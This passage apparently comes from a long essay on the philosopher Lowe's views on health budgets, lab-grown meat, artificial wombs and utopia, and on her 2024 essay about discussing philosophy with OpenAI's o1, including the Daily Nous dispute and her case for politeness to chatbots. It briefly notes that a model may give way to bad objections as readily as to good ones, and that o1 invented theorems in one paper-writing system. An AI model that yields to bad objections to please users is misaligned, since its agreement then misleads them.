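This is correct as a point about definitions, because a theory on which only outcomes matter can't be combined with one on which other things matter too. But it doesn't show that Cowen's position is incoherent, because he may hold a different theory, in which outcomes matter a great deal and rights matter as well. Many philosophers who reject consequentialism think a person may break a promise to prevent a disaster. Lowe calls herself a value pluralist, someone who thinks there are several basic values, and a pluralist can give good outcomes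 some weight.

### Health budgets

Yeoh tested her on a case in which outcomes are hard to ignore. Health services often compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year with half that quality of life counts as half. Yeoh said that saving a premature baby might cost half a million pounds, while keeping a person with diabetes alive might cost £20,000 to £30,000 a year. He said that a strict calculation tends to go against the baby, but that many people surveyed still want to spend some of the money on babies.

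The figures don't quite support him. If the half-million gave the baby 70 healthy years, each would cost about £7,000, far less than a year for the diabetic. Treating the baby would be worse value only if the treatment often fails, or if children who survive are likely to die early or live with serious disabilities.

Disability troubles Lowe most. She called it revolting to claim that a fetus with Down's syndrome has less moral value than one without it, or that an 86-year-old has less than a 17-year-old. Defenders of QALYs fairly answer that the measure is meant to rank treatments, not to judge anyone's worth. But suppose an operation would give ten more years to each of two patients, one otherwise healthy and one with a permanent disability that the scale rates at 0.7. The operation counts as ten QALYs for the healthy patient and seven for the disabled one, although the disabled patient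 may want to live just as much.

Lowe accepts that someone has to count the costs, because no health service can pay for everything. She agrees with Kant that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. She would start from urgent need. If two people have the same injury, doctors would first treat whoever reached the hospital first, or, if they arrived together, whoever was more likely to die. She admitted she was not sure she had a much better answer than the QALY (quality-adjusted life year).

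Her rule suits an emergency department, where the patients are already present. It helps an official choosing between a cancer drug and a vaccine much less, because the children who would catch measles in three years have no urgent need today. A compromise closer to her principles would count the costs and the extra years of life, without counting a year for less because the patient is disabled. But it would still leave out treatments such as hip replacements, which mostly improve life without extending it.

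### Lab-grown meat

Lowe told Yeoh that equality of respect is "probably the most important concept in morality" and lies at the heart of her liberalism. She extends a version of it to animals. She thinks it would be wrong to eat a cow even if it had lived the best possible life and died without pain, because eating the body of a once-living creature for pleasure is disrespectful. She said that people already feel something like this about human remains, and dislike seeing anyone play with a skeleton's bones. Someone with nothing else to eat would have a much better excuse than Lowe, who eats meat, including bone marrow and liver. She gave up meat for a few months, relying mainly on seafood, and regards going back to it as a failing.

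For a long time she hoped that lab-grown meat, made from animal cells without slaughter, would solve her problem. She changed her mind and wrote about it for the magazine Aeon. She argues by analogy with a video game in which players beat up and abuse women. No real woman suffers, but Lowe thinks the game is disrespectful to women in general, and that a near-perfect imitation of a steak is disrespectful to cows in the same way. She called this "probably my position" and thought lab-grown meat less bad than conventional meat.

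The analogy is weaker than it looks. The game simulates abuse, which players enjoy as abuse, whereas a lab-grown steak simulates the meat but not the killing. The diner may even have chosen it because he cares about cows. The argument also seems to count against a plant burger that passes for beef, which few vegetarians would accept. Lab-grown human flesh is a better case for Lowe. Most people would refuse to eat it even if the donor had agreed, and disrespect is one explanation for that, though disgust is another.

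Other philosophers are more welcoming. In *The Ethics of Producing In Vitro Meat*, Schaefer and Savulescu (2014) examined the charge of disrespect in detail, but they found the prospect of such meat exciting because it avoids many of the problems of farming. Loughborough University's *Moral people should support 'lab-grown' meat, even if they reject conventional meat* describes Josh Milburn's argument that a virtuous person would probably avoid conventionally farmed meat but could reasonably eat the cultivated kind. Milburn starts from moral character and, like Lowe, doesn't judge the matter by outcomes alone.

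### Artificial wombs

Lowe is more hopeful about artificial wombs. Pregnancy and birth are "brutal and risky", she said, and women lose money and opportunities at work because of them. An artificial womb could spare them this. It could also replace surrogacy, which worries her because it can exploit the woman who gives birth. Doctors could monitor and treat a fetus more easily outside the body. It would also remove an inequality that a friend pointed out to her, between the fetus of a woman who smokes and drinks heavily and that of a woman who follows all the medical advice. Her main doubt is how developing inside a machine would affect a child psychologically.

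The technology is at an early stage. Ireland explains in *To Be Born in a Bag* that several research groups are developing systems to keep extremely premature babies (born at 28 weeks or earlier) alive, and that at least one group is attempting something more radical. Projects to bring back extinct species are driving part of the work. Lowe would like to see woolly mammoths again, though she told Yeoh she would be uneasy if people revived them mainly to use them.

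Lowe wants people to settle the ethics of artificial wombs before they arrive, because she thinks new obligations arise once a technology is in place. If doctors could save a fetus of eight or ten weeks, it would become very hard to say that they shouldn't. People also tend to justify whatever they have already started doing. Her view that technology creates obligations complements her point about health budgets, that nobody can owe more than is possible. But being able to do something doesn't create a duty to do it, even though it removes an excuse for not doing it. Lowe herself asked whether the taxpayer should have to pay for artificial wombs just because they exist.

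Deciding early also has a drawback. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology, observed in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects, and hard to change once they are clear. Nobody can find out how growing in a machine affects children until some children have grown in one.

Lowe spoke to Yeoh only about women who would want to opt in, but the comparison between the two pregnant women also raises the question of compulsion. If a fetus would be safer in a machine than inside a heavy smoker, a court might one day order the transfer. Lowe's concern for the fetus would support such an order, but it would conflict with her belief in people's right to run their own lives.

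### "The good" and the two books

Philosophers often use "flourishing" to mean living well as a human being, a broader idea than pleasure or getting what one wants. The idea appeared in Lowe's account of her thesis, where she drew on Finnis, but she used neither "flourishing" nor "progress" in her long conversations with Yeoh and Sellgren. She spoke instead of "a good life" and of "the good", the term for whatever is worth having or pursuing. Philosophers usually contrast the good with "the right", which concerns what people must or must not do. Lowe has discussed this distinction at length with ChatGPT, according to Marginal Revolution's *Why you should be talking with gpt about philosophy* (2024).

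Lowe told both interviewers that there are many ways to live a good life. She thinks there are objective truths about what makes a life good, so a life isn't good just because the person living it thinks so. But she thinks each person has to work out what is good for them, because each is "the only person who can have any epistemic access to that", as quoted in Yeoh's summary of the interview. This fits her politics well, since a government that can't know what is good for someone has little justification for choosing it for them. But her claim about knowledge is too strong, because friends often notice that a job is making someone miserable before that person does.

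In a discussion of moral progress, Yeoh asked Lowe what people in a century or two might condemn about the present. Lowe was fairly confident that some current practices are wrong, and named eating meat, killing insects for fun and, with more hesitation, surrogacy. She would not predict whether later generations would recognise this, because they might be "far more stupid".

In *Freedom in Utopia*, one of the two books she is writing, Lowe imagines the best possible society to work out where freedom belongs in an account of the good. She thinks most theories of value underrate freedom. She expects this society to have less scarcity, far more local decision-making and a generous minimum for people who can't provide for themselves. Children would not choose most of what they learn. One chapter will deal with culture, where leaving everything to public demand has an obvious flaw, because people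 who have never heard of Mozart won't ask for him. She proposes a right to the opportunity to know about such things, which doesn't require proving that Mozart is objectively better.

Lowe's utopia would still have something like prisons, because people free to do wrong will sometimes do it. She once found deterrence a more convincing justification for punishment, but came to see it as consequentialist. She also considered and rejected retribution, the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. She would lock people up only to protect others, in places with education, work, green spaces and animals. Under that rule, a murderer who was certain never to kill again could be released at once, while a lesser offender who remained dangerous might be held for life. She would need some other principle to limit sentences, and the usual one, that people should be punished no more than they deserve, comes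 from the retributive theory she rejects.

The other book, *Speaking Freely*, is about free speech, and the three obstacles to speaking that she identifies come from her recent thinking about it. In February 2025 she told Yeoh's listeners to read *Freedom in Utopia*, though she said she still had to write it. AdamSmithWorks and Leboeuf both list the two books as works in progress.

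## Writing on artificial intelligence

Lowe was interested in AI well before ChatGPT existed, and at FREER she made a podcast with Matt Ridley on the ethics of AI. Her best-known writing on the subject is a December 2024 Substack essay about discussing philosophy with o1, then OpenAI's newest model. o1 was one of the first "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI has since replaced it several times, so the essay is now mainly a record of what a philosopher could get out of such a model at the end of 2024.

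### Talking philosophy with o1

Lowe calls the chatbot "Gpt". In the excerpts on Marginal Revolution, she mentions trying it on subjects including Zeno's paradoxes, humour, scepticism, and the dispute between Hilary Putnam and W. V. Quine over conceptual schemes. She asked it to persuade her to become an aesthetic expressivist, roughly someone who thinks that calling a painting beautiful expresses a feeling rather than stating a fact. She also had it play the British philosopher P. F. Strawson and answer her objections to "Freedom and Resentment". In that 1962 essay, Strawson argued that people hold one another responsible because of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which they would not give up even if determinism were true.

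Her best conversation with the model, "in many ways", was about "catastrophic moral horror", Robert Nozick's phrase for a disaster so bad that it might justify violating someone's rights. In 1974 Nozick left open whether it would. The question is awkward for critics of consequentialism like Lowe, because if a right can be overridden once enough lives are at stake, outcomes seem to have had some weight all along. She had the model argue as two versions of Nozick, against itself and against its own idea of her. One version had died in 2002, as Nozick did, while the other was still alive and, according to the model, had become a hardcore democrat.

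Lowe concluded that GPT was now really good at philosophy and "could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic". She wrote that many of her discussions with professional philosophers had been much less philosophical than her chats with it, though many others had been much more so, as had some with people who weren't professionals. She also warned that the model could be "multiply inconsistent, even in the space of a few lines", and said she would not trust it for important exegesis, which involves working out what a philosopher meant.

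She advised readers to talk to the model as an equal and to ask for its views, not for a summary. To go deeper, they should have it imagine being a particular philosopher, or someone with a particular view, and then argue with that person. They should also push back when it made mistakes, because it would accept the criticism and improve its answer. But a model that gives way to good objections may also give way to bad ones, in which case its agreement tells the user very little. A careful user would sometimes raise a bad objection on purpose to see whether the model gave way.

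### The dispute on Daily Nous

The essay reached a wider audience of philosophers through *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic*, a post on the philosophy news blog Daily Nous that drew 123 comments. In the first, Rob Hughes told readers to ask ChatGPT how a man, a boat and a goat can cross a river safely, and then to stop wasting their time. The free systems he had been using sent the man back and forth several times, on some trips without the boat. A graduate student put the question to o1, which answered after 39 seconds that the man could row the goat across.

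Several other complaints had the same weakness. Bryan Frances criticised a poor answer on the difference between true belief and knowledge, but ChatGPT had given it in December 2022, about two years before Lowe's essay. Others reported bad results without naming the model, or said they had used the free version.

Hughes then bought a $20 subscription and tested o1 itself. He asked how to get exactly four litres of water with a four-litre jug, a five-litre jug and a tap. The model filled the larger jug and poured from it into the smaller one, when it could just have filled the smaller one from the tap. He also asked how someone could walk a kilometre north, then west, then south, then east and end up where they started. This works if the walker starts half a kilometre south of the equator, because the westward and eastward stretches are then equally far from the equator and cancel out. The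 model started the walker a kilometre south of the North Pole, but the first stretch would then end at the Pole, where it is impossible to go west.

The reply that critics had used the wrong model does not explain these failures. Hughes thought they showed that o1 was matching his questions to famous puzzles instead of reasoning about them. But as another commenter pointed out, he was trying to trick the model, and Lowe's claim was about philosophical questions asked in a normal way. Later models are also much better at such puzzles.

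A more relevant test concerned the work of Lowe's father, E. J. Lowe, who divided everything that exists into four categories. A particular apple is a substance, and it belongs to the kind *apple*. Redness in general is an attribute, and this apple's own redness is a mode. Kinds and attributes are universals, which many things can share. An anonymous commenter with a doctorate and knowledge of the subject asked ChatGPT to explain the theory, and got wrong answers until they supplied the right one. They acknowledged that the paid version might do better.

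Another commenter, Kenneth, then posted a transcript from one of the paid models, without saying which. It was better, and the anonymous critic compared it to middling undergraduate work. But it included the claim that some philosophers find the theory circular, because attributes depend on modes, modes on substances, and substances on kinds. A commenter called David replied that this is not circular, since nothing in it leads from kinds back to attributes. Kenneth pasted David's criticisms into the chat, and the model produced a new objection, framed as a question about whether the redness of one apple is a different mode from the redness of another, or whether they are instances of the same universal. On E. J. Lowe's theory they are both, so this is not an objection.

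Nicolas Delon defended the essay, although he had no access to the paid version, and said that a couple of basic prompts proved little. Lowe had described long conversations in which a skilled user draws out the model's abilities, and no student writes a thesis in one sitting either. The anonymous critic answered that the model might produce something good about E. J. Lowe with enough correction, but only because an expert was there to supply it. Devin Curry made the point as a joke, saying that horses can do maths too if you first try hard to imagine that they aren't following your cues. He was alluding to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do sums but was reacting to small movements by its questioners.

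This objection would apply to any model that still needed the expert, however good it was. PhD students have supervisors who correct them, but they are supposed to need less correcting as they go on, and at the end they defend the thesis alone. Ben Levinstein had tried something like the unaided version. He was building a system in which a committee of models writes a philosophy paper, with some drafting and others criticising. When he used o1, it increasingly built technical frameworks that made no sense and invented theorems. He banned technical topics and switched to Claude, a rival model from Anthropic.

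Lowe had already conceded the complaint about exegesis, so it needed no test. Critics asked how a model could get a doctorate if she wouldn't trust it to say what a philosopher meant. Her way of working explains why this troubled her less than it troubled them. She told Sellgren that when she wrote her thesis she was interested in Locke's arguments but not much in Locke as a historical person, and that she would rather engage with the strongest version of an argument than the one its author intended. For that purpose, a model that gets Strawson wrong can still be useful if the objection it wrongly attributes to him is a good one. But she also told Sellgren that an important part of philosophy is working out what the argument is before evaluating it. And "any philosophical topic" includes Kant's theory of space and Aristotle on the soul, where a thesis consists largely of exegesis.

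David also complained, fairly, that Lowe had published only one screenshot of her conversations. She was making a strong claim about quality, and readers could have judged it for themselves from two or three full transcripts, especially the one with the two Nozicks.

### Lowe's reply

Lowe answered her critics on Then Do Better in February 2025. She thought some of them probably hadn't read her piece or tried the later, "more pricey" version. She compared them to people who are offered eternal life for half of what they own and refuse because they are saving up for something important. She remembered that version costing 200 pounds or dollars. OpenAI sold a $200-a-month subscription that included a slower and more thorough version of o1, so she may have been using a better system than the one Hughes got for $20.

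Her reply works against Frances and the users of free systems, and it may also apply to Hughes's puzzles and some of Levinstein's trouble. It doesn't address the concession about exegesis, the single screenshot, or the point that an expert was supplying much of the quality.

In the same interview she made the smaller, more defensible claim that ChatGPT was increasingly a very good philosopher, "certainly in terms of philosophical tool or resource", for people willing to put in the philosophical work. The experience of Daniel Greco, another commenter on Daily Nous, supports this. He thought the line about the PhD was hyperbole but agreed with her general point. He had given an ordinary OpenAI model a book he was responding to and several paragraphs of his own reactions. It mostly repeated his ideas, and none of its objections was good enough to use. But reading his thoughts in other words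 gave him a new way to frame the discussion, and he compared the exchange to talking with a patient colleague who isn't especially creative. Models have improved a lot since then, so a user today might find them more creative.

### Good manners towards a chatbot

Lowe's first piece of advice was to treat the model as an equal in order to have better conversations. The separate question of whether anyone owes it good treatment came up when Yeoh mentioned that he says "please" and "thank you" to ChatGPT. Lowe does too. She admitted to having once bullied it while trying to find out whether it was a consequentialist, and said she felt "morally dirty" afterwards.

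She doubted "bullied" was the right word, because ChatGPT probably has no moral status and so can't be wronged. One probably can't be awful to a wall, she said. But she thinks people have obligations to themselves, including an obligation to try to become good, so they should practise behaving well even when nobody else is affected. Kant made a similar argument about animals. He thought a man who shoots his faithful old dog does not wrong the dog, but damages the kindness in himself that he owes to other people.

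Obligations to oneself raise an old puzzle. If I owe you £10, you can release me from the debt, so if I owe something to myself, it seems that I can release myself whenever I like, and an obligation I can cancel at will hardly binds me. Lowe can answer this because she believes there are objective truths about what makes a life good. If being cruel is bad for me whatever I think about it, giving myself permission changes nothing. Her argument also depends on a psychological claim, that shouting at software makes people worse. That may be true of someone who does it every evening for pleasure, but it is less obviously true of a philosopher who once pressed a chatbot too hard about consequentialism.

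Oddly, Lowe didn't apply her argument about lab-grown meat to chatbots. That argument relied on the example of a video game that disrespects women in general although no real woman suffers. A chatbot imitates human conversation much more closely than a video game imitates a woman, so by the same reasoning abusing a chatbot might disrespect human beings in general. This would give her a reason for good manners that doesn't depend on their effect on the user's character.

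Others have become less sure that the chatbot itself doesn't matter. The Prindle Institute (2025), an American ethics centre, had once published an argument much like Lowe's, that cruelty to AI systems could become a habit and spread to other targets. It later found the question more complicated, because statements by Anthropic and Elon Musk seemed to imply that chatbots could be harmed, or at least might be.

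Theories of consciousness don't settle whether AI can be conscious. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes Global Workspace theory as probably the leading scientific one. It holds, roughly, that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. The theory's best-known advocate, Stanislas Dehaene, argued with two colleagues in 2017 that a few straightforward changes could make a self-driving car conscious. Integrated Information Theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system works as a single whole, may even imply that some existing AI systems are slightly conscious. Many philosophers reject both theories, and some think that only living things can be conscious.

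Lowe's argument has the advantage that people can decide to be polite without first resolving any of this. But it covers only how people treat chatbots in person. Suppose a company sets a million copies of a model to work on a task that would be miserable for any creature able to feel it. Nobody is being cruel or picking up bad habits, so her argument gives the company no reason to stop. If AI systems turn out to have moral status, cases like this would matter far more than rudeness.

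Yeoh also mentioned AI soldiers when asking about artificial wombs, but Lowe discussed only the wombs. She said people should settle the ethics of a technology before it arrives, but did not say what this would mean for weapons or AI regulation.

### Universities and blogs

Lowe said in her interview with Leboeuf, held after her podcast began in July 2025, that she assumes AI will break down the universities' monopoly on producing "academic goods", and that blog posts will then become much more central to philosophy. She thinks this would be a good thing, but she didn't explain how it would happen.

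Philosophy needs no laboratory, so universities never had much of a monopoly on writing it. They do provide training, colleagues to argue with, salaries, and degrees that help strangers decide whom to take seriously. AI can already do some of the work of a tutor or a colleague, as Greco found, but it can't pay a salary or award a doctorate. Robbins, in *Universities would prefer not to*, is as impatient with universities as Lowe is. She compares them to the Victorian Post Office, which saw no need for the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys. But she also stresses that nobody else grants college degrees. Lowe's own blog doesn't quite show that philosophers can do without universities, since she has a doctorate and a post at a research centre attached to one.

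Her prediction looks stronger for journals. Asterisk's *Saving Academics from Themselves*, written from within the social sciences, warns that peer review is breaking down as submissions rise, and that professors may try to ban AI altogether, turning themselves into "a sort of dockworkers union of knowledge". If journals become slower and more hostile to new methods, good writers have more reason to go elsewhere. But AI also makes blog posts easier to produce, and readers with too much to choose from will probably stick to names they already know, which would help Lowe more than an unknown graduate student.

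The o1 essay was a small test of doing philosophy by blog. After Lowe posted it, two other blogs picked it up, and strangers soon found a bad argument in a transcript and paid for a subscription to check her claim. But the discussion mixed careful criticism with a two-year-old transcript and a lot of sneering, and no editor required Lowe to produce her evidence.

Many of her colleagues are much less optimistic about AI. Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI* gives ChatGPT's summary of a debate among philosophers over using AI for literature reviews, in which reactions ranged from enthusiasm to "existential alarm". Some thought that reading and writing are part of philosophy itself, so handing them over to AI would empty it of meaning. Harvey Lederman, a philosophy professor, writes in the University of Texas magazine Life & Letters (2026) that he is among the pessimists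 who are "filled with dread" that AI could end work as a source of meaning in people's lives.

Lowe agrees with the first group about what philosophy is. She told Leboeuf that it is a way of life for her, and that she feels a bit frustrated when doing anything else. But she uses the chatbot to have more philosophical conversations, and still does the reading and writing herself. Someone who values philosophy this way would have no reason to give it up if a machine became better at it, just as chess players did not give up chess. Lederman's worry is harder to answer for philosophers who depend on a university salary, because a university that can get its teaching and research from a machine may stop paying people to do them.
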